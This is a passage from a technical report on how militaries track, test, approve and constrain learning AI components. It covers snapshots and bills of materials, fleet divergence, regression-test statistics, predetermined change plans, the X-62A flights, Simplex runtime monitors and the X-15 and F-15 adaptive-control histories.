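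When the hashes differ, though, an engineer learns only that something changed. A hash changes as much after a trivial adjustment to one weight as after a disastrous retraining. Each hash also covers only one file, so a matching hash for the weights does not show that the threshold or the prompt is unchanged. Hashing an agent's memory tells engineers little, because the memory changes with every note and will never match the approved copy. A hash also cannot show that the approved file was sound to begin with, which matters when an enemy may have tampered with it.

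A **state snapshot** is a copy of what the system holds at one moment, including its weights, memory, settings and clock. Engineers can load it into a test rig to see how the system would have behaved, or restore it after a bad update. But the snapshot starts to go out of date as soon as the system resumes learning, and it leaves out the databases and sensors that the system consulted, which may have changed since. Snapshots can also be large. A model with 100 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a one-megabit-per-second radio link.

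A **bill of materials** lists what went into a product. For ordinary software, it names the components and their suppliers, so engineers can look up which products contain a flawed component. Lugo and Davis describe an AI version that adds the lineage of the datasets and the settings used in training. If a batch of training images turns out to contain mislabelled vehicles, staff can find every model trained on it. But two models with the same bill of materials can still have different weights, because training usually involves random choices. The list also omits anything the model learned after it left the developer. A buyer who starts from somebody else's pre-trained model may not know everything that went into it.

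The three records together cover most of what matters for a recogniser that changes only when engineers release a new version, but much less for an agent that keeps accumulating memory.

### A change with no new version

The task-group agent that Richard and colleagues imagine stores inferences that look just like observations to the officer coming on watch. For example, at ten in the evening the radar might pick up a vessel close to a fishing ground and receive no identification signal from it. The agent concludes that the vessel is a trawler and stores that conclusion. The officer who takes over at midnight sees the vessel labelled as a trawler and has no reason to ask where that label came from.

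The inference also affects what the agent does next. In Richard and colleagues' scenario, the agent chooses which platforms to query based on the gaps it finds in the picture. A vessel it has labelled a trawler no longer appears as a gap, so the agent may not check it again. The configuration record at midnight would still show no change to the system.

Regression tests check whether a change has damaged something that worked before. They normally follow a declared release, and Richard and colleagues found no established method for setting a new baseline when a system's behaviour has changed without a release. They also cite research in which agents with memory often failed to preserve information about causes and objectives over long tasks, so a system's memory may lose information as well as gain it.

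Better records would solve part of this. Each entry in the agent's memory could carry a label giving its source, its time, the model version that wrote it, and whether it was an observation or an inference. The officer could then see that the trawler was an inference. If the radar later proved faulty, engineers could find and delete everything the agent had concluded from the radar's reports. The software around the model should write the labels, because a model that confuses inferences with observations will probably mislabel them too.

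A snapshot at each change of watch would let investigators reconstruct what the officer had in front of her. Neither measure would show when the memory had changed enough to need a retest. Every snapshot will differ from the last, so someone would have to set a limit on how much change to allow, and nobody yet has much evidence for where to set it.

### Forty vehicles that learn separately

The problem grows when each system in a fleet learns separately. Suppose an army fields 40 scout vehicles with the same recogniser, and each copy adjusts its weights whenever its crew confirms or rejects an alert. After a day there are 40 different recognisers with the same version number. West and colleagues raised a similar worry about units that each fix their own drones, but here the fleet diverges without anyone making a repair.

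Freezing the recognisers in all 40 vehicles keeps them in one configuration. If each vehicle completes 25 trials in a week without a failure, the army has 1,000 results for a single recogniser, and the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. If the vehicles had been learning separately, each recogniser would have only its own 25 results, which support a bound of about 11 per cent, even before allowing for changes during the week. The pooled results would still give evidence about the fleet's average failure rate, but an average can conceal one bad vehicle. If 39 recognisers were perfect and one failed 11 per cent of the time, the average would be under 0.3 per cent, and the bad one would still complete its 25 trials without a failure about once in 18 attempts.

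The disadvantage of freezing is that no vehicle improves. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one vehicle can use it against the other 39.

**Periodic merging** lets the vehicles learn from one another. In the simplest version, each vehicle sends its images and its crew's corrections to a depot, where engineers retrain one model and issue it to every vehicle. They could also average the 40 sets of weights, which avoids moving the images, but averaging can cancel out what the vehicles learned. For example, if vehicles in woodland raise their alarm threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 because tree stumps cause false alarms, and an equal number in open country lower theirs to 0.6, the average is 0.7 and both adjustments are lost. Either method produces a new model with no test record of its own.

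Some vehicles will also miss the update. If each has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it in a given week, an average of four of the 40 will still have the old version, and the chance that all 40 have the new one is about 1.5 per cent. The army would need to know which vehicles had missed it, for the same reason that the Patriot office needed to know which batteries had the corrected software.

**Individual records** allow for differences between vehicles by keeping a separate history for each serial number: the version it started from, what it has learned and regular snapshots. After an accident, investigators could reconstruct the recogniser involved and check whether others had learned the same thing. Daily snapshots over a 90-day deployment would come to 3,600 configurations. At 200 megabytes each, they would fit on an ordinary disk, but sending one day's set over that one-megabit link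 would take nearly 18 hours. The vehicles could keep the snapshots on board until they returned to base, but if a vehicle were destroyed, its history would be lost too.

Testing the 40 recognisers is a bigger obstacle than storing their histories, which do not show how well each one works. To support a claim that every vehicle's failure rate is below 1 per cent after each day of learning, testers would need to run 300 trials per vehicle, or 12,000 a day, without a failure. At five minutes a trial, that would occupy about 42 test rigs around the clock.

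For a target recogniser, merging is probably the best choice, with vehicles gathering data between releases but not learning from it. The army then has few versions to test and can still respond to a new decoy. Each vehicle's record would list only its version, local settings and running time. Separate learning makes more sense for adjustments that differ between vehicles, such as correcting for a slightly misaligned camera, where engineers can record a few numbers and limit how much they can change.

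### The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction

The Pentagon now requires part of this record. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, effective 8 September. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This record goes into a package of evidence about the software and serves much like a software bill of materials. The instruction also treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security.

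The requirement mainly concerns AI as a tool for making software. If a coding assistant wrote part of a ship's display program, the team must record which assistant it used. The agent that decides what appears on that display has not generated or tested any software, so on a literal reading the clause does not cover it. The instruction's stated purpose is broader and refers to tracing "AI-driven components", so a cautious programme office might include the agent anyway. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the clause in the same words.

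Even on the broader reading, the clause covers only models, versions and datasets, which are only part of what determines a learning system's behaviour. It does not mention thresholds, prompts, tool permissions or retained memory, and it does not require a record of which ship or vehicle holds which version or how long that version has been running. Harper reports a separate duty to monitor performance benchmarks continuously while AI-enabled capabilities are in operation. This monitoring might reveal that the recognisers in a fleet were getting worse, but without a record for each vehicle, engineers would have to work out afterwards which recognisers had changed and how.

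## Testing and releasing a change

A record of which recogniser each vehicle carries is useful only once somebody has decided which version they should all carry. Retraining makes that decision awkward because the new weights have no test history, and the old ones, though they have a long history, have the fault that prompted the retraining.

The 40 scout vehicles are an example of this decision. The enemy has begun to put out decoys, wooden frames with a stove inside that look warm to a thermal camera, and the recogniser raises an alert for most of them. Crews have sent a few hundred images of decoys to the depot, where engineers propose to retrain the model and issue a new version to the whole fleet.

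### What could the change affect?

Engineers begin with impact analysis, tracing what a change could affect so that testers know where to look. In ordinary software, they can often identify the limits of a change's effects. The Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from everything else and lets testers check a minor change without repeating every test. If the scout vehicle's steering code runs separately from the recogniser, new recogniser weights should not affect the steering code. But the same guidebook warns that modular designs can hide growing dependencies between modules. A route planner that steers away from alerts will drive differently when the alerts change, even if its own code stays the same.

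Retraining can alter every weight in the recogniser, so analysts can't separate the parts a change affects from the parts it doesn't. They can still trace how the recogniser's alerts affect the rest of the system, and the guidebook describes a method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map which parts of the system control which others. For each command, they then ask what would happen if it were not given, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong length of time. One team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

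Impact analysis produces a list of things to test, with no probabilities attached. Its quality varies with the analysts, who may overlook something. In the guidebook's hypothetical example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. An analyst who knew only that the vehicle had become better at avoiding branches would have no particular reason to test it on a brown ploughed field.

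### Choosing tests and pass marks

The engineers want fewer false alarms, but the crews also need the recogniser to go on finding vehicles. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. A test with 100 enemy vehicles and 50 decoys might go like this:

| Version | Vehicles found | Decoys mistaken for vehicles | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
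|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 40 | 69% | 90% | 0.78 |
| New | 80 | 5 | 94% | 80% | 0.86 |

The new version has a higher F1 score, a common way of combining precision and recall, even though it misses twice as many vehicles. That might suit a crew that has been wasting shells on plywood, but probably not one that drives ahead of the infantry. The Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cautions that decision makers on most real missions have a preference between models with the same F1 score. Testers therefore need to set a separate limit for each measure before they see the results.

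When the decoy is new, labelled images will be scarce. For such cases, the AI guidebook suggests metamorphic testing. For example, a tester darkens an image slightly and checks that the recogniser's answer stays the same. These checks need no labels, so testers can run thousands of them on an overnight update, although a recogniser that gives the same wrong answer each time will pass them all.

### How retraining damages old abilities

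Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability when a model trains on something new. A recogniser with two weights can show how this happens. It adds 0.7 to an object's score if the object is warm and 0.3 if it has a canvas cover, and it raises an alert at 0.6. A canvas-covered truck with its engine running scores 1.0. A warm decoy with no canvas cover scores 0.7 and causes a false alarm.

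The engineers now train the model on decoys alone, with a target score of zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the feature that the weight multiplies. Since decoys have no canvas, the canvas weight stays at 0.3 while the heat weight falls towards zero. The false alarms stop, but the truck's score also falls to about 0.3, and the scout vehicle drives past the truck. Training on trucks and decoys together would have produced weights of 0 for heat and 1 for canvas, which give the correct score for both objects.

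Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured the effect in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022). They trained a small network to read handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and then tested it on all ten. It got about 20 per cent right, the score expected if it could recognise only the last pair. The same kind of network reached about 98 per cent when trained on all ten digits together. The test was harsh because the network was not retrained on any earlier digits, and a depot that mixes old images with the new ones should get much better results.

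The depot can do this only if it has the old images, and it must also get the mixture right. The AI guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes finds them in pictures that contain none. A recogniser trained on too many decoys might similarly mistake real tanks for decoys. If the engineers generate artificial images because they have too few real ones, the model may learn a pattern found only in the artificial images.

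The autonomy guidebook discusses forgetting in systems that learn in the field, where everyday use may crowd out training for rare but important situations. The same could happen at a depot. Crews send in images of what they meet every day, so the covered truck, being rare, may be missing from the new images.

### Regression tests

A regression test for the recogniser runs the new version on images that the old version handled correctly. Schmidt and colleagues want such tests because a fix can introduce new bugs, and they point out that checking for these bugs is getting harder at the pace of modern updates.

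With ordinary code, testers can usually insist that every old test still passes. Retraining a recogniser changes some of its answers for no obvious reason, so the same rule would block nearly every release. It is more workable for testers to allow no new errors on a short list of cases, such as friendly vehicles and ambulances, and to compare success rates by category on everything else.

The categories matter because an average can completely hide forgetting. If covered trucks make up 4 per cent of the test images and the new version misses all of them, the overall success rate falls by up to 4 percentage points. If better results on decoys raise it by the same amount, the overall rate stays the same. In a test set of 250 images, only ten would show covered trucks, enough to reveal a total loss but not to measure a partial one.

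### How many trials?

Testers cannot show that two versions are exactly equal, so they choose a margin and try to show that the new version is no worse than that. Say the old recogniser succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the army will tolerate a loss of at most 5 points. The testers accept a 5 per cent chance of passing a version that is exactly 5 points worse, and they want an 80 per cent chance of passing one that is just as good as the old one. These two choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. If each version gets its own set of cases, the number of trials per version is:

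(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.05² ≈ 790

The two products in brackets are the variances of a single trial of each version, and they add up to 0.32. The comparison therefore needs about 1,580 trials.

Running both versions on the same cases is much cheaper. When both succeed or both fail, the case says nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If the versions disagree on 10 per cent of cases and are equally good overall, 0.10 replaces 0.32 in the formula, and the answer falls to about 250 cases. More disagreement means more cases:

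| Design | Cases | Model runs | Days on one test rig, at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cases for each version | 1,580 | 1,580 | 5.5 |
| Same cases, 20% disagreement | 495 | 990 | 3.4 |
| Same cases, 10% disagreement | 250 | 500 | 1.7 |

With weekly updates, the first design would take up most of the week and leave little time for retraining, while the third would fit easily. The fleet's 1,000 trials a week, 25 per vehicle, would also cover the 250 fresh cases the third design needs, but not 1,580. However, images of the same tank from one patrol are not independent, so the fleet would supply fewer than 1,000 independent cases a week.

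Of the 250 test cases, only the 25 or so on which the versions disagree affect the result. The full set supports a claim only about the average across vehicle types. Testers who wanted the same assurance for each of eight vehicle types would need about 2,000 cases. One good update in five will also fail the test, or about ten a year.

Small losses can also add up. A version that is really 1 percentage point worse than its predecessor would pass this test about 64 per cent of the time. Ten such releases would lower the success rate from 80 per cent to 70 without any single comparison looking alarming. The testers can guard against this by comparing each candidate with both last week's release and a fixed baseline, the last version to go through a full set of tests.

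### Why a test set wears out

A test image is good evidence of how a model will perform on unseen images only if it has not influenced the model. This is true the first time the engineers use a test set. When they then examine the failures, collect similar images and retrain, the test set influences the model even though no test image has been copied into the training data. The next version will tend to score better on the test set than on the battlefield.

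Choosing the best score has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at the failures. On 250 cases, a recogniser with a true success rate of 80 per cent will typically score within 2.5 points of that rate. If the engineers try 20 equally good candidates whose errors are unrelated, the best will score about 85 per cent on average, by luck alone. Candidates retrained from the same parent share many errors, so the inflation is smaller, perhaps two or three points if any two of them disagree on 10 per cent of cases. That is still about half of the 5-point margin. A team that releases weekly will have tried 20 versions within five months.

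The AI guidebook describes the usual defence, which is to set aside test data that nobody uses in training, with additional sets for testers independent of the development team. It puts the share typically held back at 10 to 30 per cent. The autonomy guidebook adds that test data should keep up with changing conditions and threats. For the scout fleet, testers could have a sealed set of 250 new cases for each release, or 13,000 a year. They would open each set once, then give it to the engineers to use as regression tests. Regression tests are meant to be reused and can show that the recogniser has kept its known abilities, but after a few rounds their pass rate is a poor estimate of how often it will succeed in the field.

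Fresh cases can be biased too. If the vehicles save only the images that set off an alert, the test set will contain none of the trucks that the old recogniser missed. Saving some images at random would fix this, but people would then have to label many images that show only trees.

### From the test rig to the fleet

So far the testers have looked only at the model. Integration tests check whether it still works as part of the vehicle. The AI guidebook calls for these tests to proceed in stages, starting with a purely digital simulation, then a mixture of simulation and real hardware, then prototypes, and finally pre-production equipment. Each stage can expose faults that image tests miss. For example, if the new model takes 0.3 seconds per image where the old one took 0.1, a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels three metres between results instead of one. If a fault found late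 comes from the model, the engineers may have to retrain it and repeat much of the earlier testing.

The next step is a limited release. A few vehicles can first run the new recogniser in the background, recording its answers without showing them to anyone. Then perhaps four crews use it for a week, with approval from whoever authorises releases in that theatre. At 25 trials each, they produce 100 results. A fault that occurs once in 50 uses has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in those trials, but a fault that occurs once in 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance. The four vehicles may also spend the whole week in one valley, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

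Crews notice a false alarm when they look at the reported target and find a stove in a wooden frame, but they do not notice a truck that the recogniser missed. To help find such misses, the old version can keep running in the background while the vehicle saves the images on which the two versions disagree. Those images would reveal a covered truck that the new version no longer recognises, but not a target that both versions miss.

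If the four crews have no trouble, the depot can release the new version in larger batches. Until the release is complete, the fleet will run both versions, and two vehicles may report the same object differently. Full release produces far more evidence than any test, but by then the crews are relying on the system. The autonomy guidebook recommends continuing to test after acceptance, partly because many high-consequence failures are too rare to find beforehand.

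Rollback, a return to the previous version, limits the harm if a change goes wrong. It is simple for a recogniser without memory, provided that each vehicle has kept the old weights. It is harder if the new version of an agent has been writing notes that the old one cannot read, or if the route planner has since changed to suit the new alerts. Vehicles out of radio contact will miss the order and keep running the bad version. Rollback also brings back the old fault, so the crews return to chasing decoys. The depot should decide in advance how bad the new version has to be before rolling back is the better choice, and should rehearse the switch on real vehicles.

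### Approving changes in advance

Fast testing achieves little if each release then waits a month for approval. One remedy is to approve a class of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed civil model. A manufacturer that significantly alters an authorised device normally has to apply again. Under a law passed in December 2022, the agency can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the changes it describes without a new application.

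The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. For example, the manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might get approval to retrain it for another brand of scanner, as long as it still meets the agreed standard. The plan would not let the manufacturer adapt it to look for tumours, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

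A plan for the scout recogniser could be much the same. It might allow retraining on new images of the existing vehicle types, with the same model design and alert threshold. It would require a test on 250 sealed cases, no new errors on friendly vehicles and a week's trial with four crews. The plan would not cover adding a new type of target or any change that triggers a legal duty to review the weapon again.

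This should work about as well as it does in medicine for some changes, such as those that help the recogniser cope with snow or a new camera. It is harder to rely on when an enemy is trying to defeat the recogniser, because the plan's pass marks rest on test cases that are supposed to resemble future use. An enemy who sees decoys failing will build different ones, and the test cases may then no longer resemble what the recogniser meets. Software that detects strokes does not have this problem, because strokes do not change their appearance in response to better detection.

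Suppose decoys make up 10 per cent of the test cases, and the new version handles 60 per cent of them correctly, against about 82 per cent of everything else. Its overall success rate is 80 per cent, and it passes. If the enemy then deploys enough decoys to make up half of the objects the vehicles encounter, the rate falls to about 71 per cent, even though the recogniser has not changed and everyone has followed the plan. An enemy who learned the plan's limits could do more damage by going just beyond them, for instance by modifying his trucks enough that they count as a new type of target and force a full review.

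The agreed procedure transfers to weapons. It sets who tests, with how many cases, against what limits, and when to roll back. Advance approval is much weaker as a promise about performance. An army could strengthen it by setting a pass mark for each category, so that a shift towards decoys undermines the result less, and by having a red team (testers who play the enemy) supply some of the cases. The approval should also expire after weeks, because the Excalibur shell lost most of its accuracy in Ukraine within weeks or months. If a new decoy appears sooner, the approval should not carry over automatically.

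### The X-62A: new software between flights

The best-documented American case of frequent changes to learned flight software is the X-62A test aircraft, also called VISTA. This heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California carried DARPA's dogfighting agents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew different algorithms on it in December 2022. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the second flight, with a completely different AI, took off less than two hours after the first. The team could revise the software, reload it and fly again within hours.

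*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 lines a flight. The total includes both learned models and the ordinary code around them without distinguishing the two, and a model's weights are not normally counted in lines, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone retrained an agent. The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023, or roughly two a month (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers sometimes changed the flight-control software within a day, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). They also sometimes uploaded AI software while the jet was in the air (Defense News, 2024).

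The quick changes followed a slow process, which *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a "rigorous build up" through software simulation and then simulation with real hardware before any live flight. DARPA still found some differences between simulated and real results, as it had expected. In the air, the team tried defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in a little over a second.

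Safety pilots were aboard throughout and could disengage the AI without relying on it. Kohler writes that they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is hard to reconcile with Josh Wallin's account of pilots switching the agent off during many of its novel manoeuvres, unless he was describing other flights. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* says the aircraft also has 30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that an added layer of software limits passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, though with a human pilot at the controls.

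The team could fly an unproven agent because it could rely on the pilot and the aircraft's protections if the agent misbehaved. The flights are good evidence that a force can test changing software safely, but much weaker evidence that each change improved the agent, since officials declined to say how often it won. The commandant of the Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense in 2024 that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

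More recent work on the X-62A has been slower, or at least the reported times cover more of the process. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live jet in eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor. Integrating the agents with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months, which the company presents as fast. A scout vehicle's recogniser is simpler to install than an AI agent that flies a fighter, but a frontline unit that updates it every week will not have a test pilot on board, as the X-62A does.

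## Keeping a learning component within limits during operation

In runtime assurance, software does the job that the safety pilots did on the X-62A. A monitor checks the unverified component's behavior and switches control to a trusted fallback before the component can break a set limit. Engineers have to show that the monitor and the fallback work, which is usually much easier than showing that the component does. Most of that evidence remains valid after the component is retrained, because retraining doesn't change the monitor or the fallback.

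### Handing over control

The standard arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make it the last layer of protection in a design for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models. Suppose an uncrewed version of the scout vehicle must not cross a certain line on the map, because there are mines beyond it. Its Simplex arrangement would have four parts:

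1. The learning controller drives. Nobody has verified it, and the depot may replace it every week.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed several times a second.
3. The switching rule compares those readings with a limit and selects which controller drives.
4. The fallback brakes in a straight line until the vehicle stops. It is simple enough for engineers to verify.

The engineers first work out the safe set, which here is every combination of position and speed from which the fallback can still stop the vehicle short of the line. A vehicle doing 10 metres per second with 5 metres to go is already outside the safe set because its brakes cannot stop it in time. Control therefore passes to the fallback whenever the learning controller's next command could take the vehicle out of the safe set before the monitor checks again.

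Testers can measure how well the monitor and brakes work without knowing much about the learning controller. By the rule of three, 3,000 test stops without a failure would support a claimed failure rate below one in 1,000. If the controller heads for the line on one trip in 100, the vehicle should cross it less than once in 100,000 trips. If bad retraining sent the vehicle towards the line on every trip, that limit would rise to one in 1,000. This is much worse, but the testers would have established it before the new version existed. These limits may not hold if the new version has also learned to drive faster or use steep tracks, because it will then need kinds of stops that the 3,000 tests did not cover.

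### Stopping before a line

Let d be the distance to the line, v the speed and b the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the margin left over is:

h = d − v²/(2b)

The safe set is every state in which h is zero or more. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the fallback must take over at least that far from the line.

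This assumes that the brakes respond at once to an accurate reading. Suppose half a second passes between the position measurement and the moment the brakes bite. The vehicle covers 5 metres in that time and has only 7.5 metres left in which to brake. It crosses the line at about 6.3 metres per second and stops 5 metres inside the minefield. To allow for a delay of τ seconds, the engineers subtract the distance travelled in that time:

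h = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

The fallback now takes over at 17.5 metres. That is too late if the learning controller is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during the half-second delay, because the vehicle will be doing 11 metres per second when braking starts and will need 20.4 metres to stop. If mud halves the braking, the vehicle needs 30 metres even at a steady speed. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the engineers' figures for delay, acceleration and braking. Zheng and colleagues want such assumptions, including sensor quality and limits on delay, written into explicit contracts between components, so that people and monitors can check whether they still hold.

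Switching at the last moment makes for abrupt driving. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. The function is the margin h itself, and the condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current value. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 5 metres by at most 5. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts inside the safe set and always meets the condition stays inside it.

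For the vehicle without delay, the condition becomes a limit on its acceleration u, where a negative value means braking:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 10 metres per second, with α at 1 per second, the limit works out as follows:

| Distance to the line (metres) | Margin h (metres) | What the condition permits |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5 | 20 | Acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 22.5 | 10 | A steady speed, or slower |
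| 17.5 | 5 | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 12.5 | 0 | Braking at the full 4 m/s² |

Software between the learning controller and the wheels passes on any command that meets the condition and replaces any other with the closest command that does. To allow for the delay, the software can apply the condition to where the vehicle will be when the command takes effect, which adds 5 metres to each distance in the table if the speed is steady. A smaller α makes the software intervene earlier and more gently, but it also keeps the learning controller away from ground it could have used safely.

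### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. The third of the three built had an adaptive control system, which adjusted its own gains in flight, as the adaptive guided bomb does. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and was designed to hold it there by keeping the oscillation below a preset size. This let it adjust to thin or dense air without measuring the air. The system flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

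The gain was sometimes too high. As an X-15 descended into thicker air, slack in the mechanical controls delayed the reduction in gain, leaving it above the value at which oscillations grow. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll. Large, slow signals had masked the small, fast ones that the gain changer was supposed to measure, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

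On 15 November 1967 the system contributed to the death of Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him he looked "real good". He later switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to turn off the adaptive system, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2015) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

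The X-15 came out of the spin after about half a minute, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

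Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to several failures. Management had not required environmental testing of the experiment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems. But the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and the researchers think turning off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the accident.

A runtime monitor might have turned the adaptive system off for Adams. Control surfaces swinging at their maximum rate are easy to detect, and 17 seconds is more than enough time for a computer to respond. The adaptive system did have monitors for failed electronic parts, but a working part can still command a destructive movement. A monitor for such movements would have needed power and sensors that the electrical fault could not affect, and a fixed-gain controller to switch to. It is uncertain whether Adams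 could then have pulled out of the dive.

Engineers continued to develop adaptive control. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in simulation and used later theory to produce a design they describe as provably correct. A proof helps, but it covers only the property that someone chose to prove, as experience with another NASA aircraft showed.

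### A neural network on an F-15

In early 2006 NASA began flying a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted its weights in flight to keep the aircraft controllable after damage. The team simulated two kinds of damage. In one, they froze a surface of the horizontal tail, which halved the response to a pitch command and added an unwanted roll. In the other, they used small extra wings near the nose to make the aircraft less stable.

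The network had limited authority over the aircraft. According to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, the learning code ran on a separate single-channel processor, while the control laws ran on a computer with four redundant channels. Between the two, a floating limiter kept a window around the network's output. If the output jumped outside the window, the limiter held it at the edge, moved the window toward it at a set rate and started a counter. If the excursion lasted too long, or the output reached a fixed outer limit, the system entered a "down mode". The team observed safety disengagements only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

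The learning still made the aircraft harder to fly in some conditions. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) had two pilots fly in close formation with another aircraft and rate the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 worst. With a frozen tail surface, the network generally improved the pitch response but did not consistently improve the ratings. One pilot also got into a rolling oscillation in which his corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that when the surface was frozen in its normal position, the average rating for precise tracking worsened from 4 to 5 with the network on. The rating from the pilot who had experienced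 the oscillation went from 4 to 7. They caution that more ratings would be needed for a definitive conclusion. The network did significantly better at restoring pitch performance when the aircraft had lost stability.

The precautions caused some of the trouble. The engineers had set the network to ignore any error smaller than 120 per cent of those seen in simulation with a healthy aircraft, so that it would not learn from trivial errors. The roll errors during the oscillation fell below that threshold, so the network ignored them. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that a larger value for one roll weight, still within its limit, would have restored the normal response. A pitch weight reached its limit, which may have reduced the improvement in pitch.

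Delay also did harm here. Signals between the network and the flight computer took four or five cycles of 0.0125 seconds, or up to about a sixteenth of a second. The aircraft therefore always lagged slightly behind the pilot's command, and the network treated the lag as an error to correct. It increased its weight on the command, effectively raising the gain, and the resulting oscillation produced more error to learn from. Burken and colleagues note that the design came with a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay within bounds. Staying within those bounds does not guarantee that the pilot can hold formation without difficulty.

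They removed the input that had caused most of this growth, simplified the thresholds and slowed the learning. In flight, the new version did significantly better with frozen surfaces than either the first version or no network. But the first version had gone through simulation and flown inside its limits while performing worse on some tasks than no network at all. A limiter can make it safe to discover such a problem in flight, but discovering it still requires comparing the aircraft with and without the learning component.

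### Automatic ground collision avoidance

US fighters already carry a monitor with a fallback, though it overrides the pilot rather than a learning component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that when the system takes over, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. The Air Force began fielding it on the F-16 in autumn 2014, and it reached the F-35 in 2019.

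The recovery starts at the last instant so that pilots do not find the system a nuisance. F-16s had earlier carried six manual warning systems. An official on the programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. None of the six could help an unconscious pilot. The official's team concluded that the new system had to act on its own and be "nuisance free".

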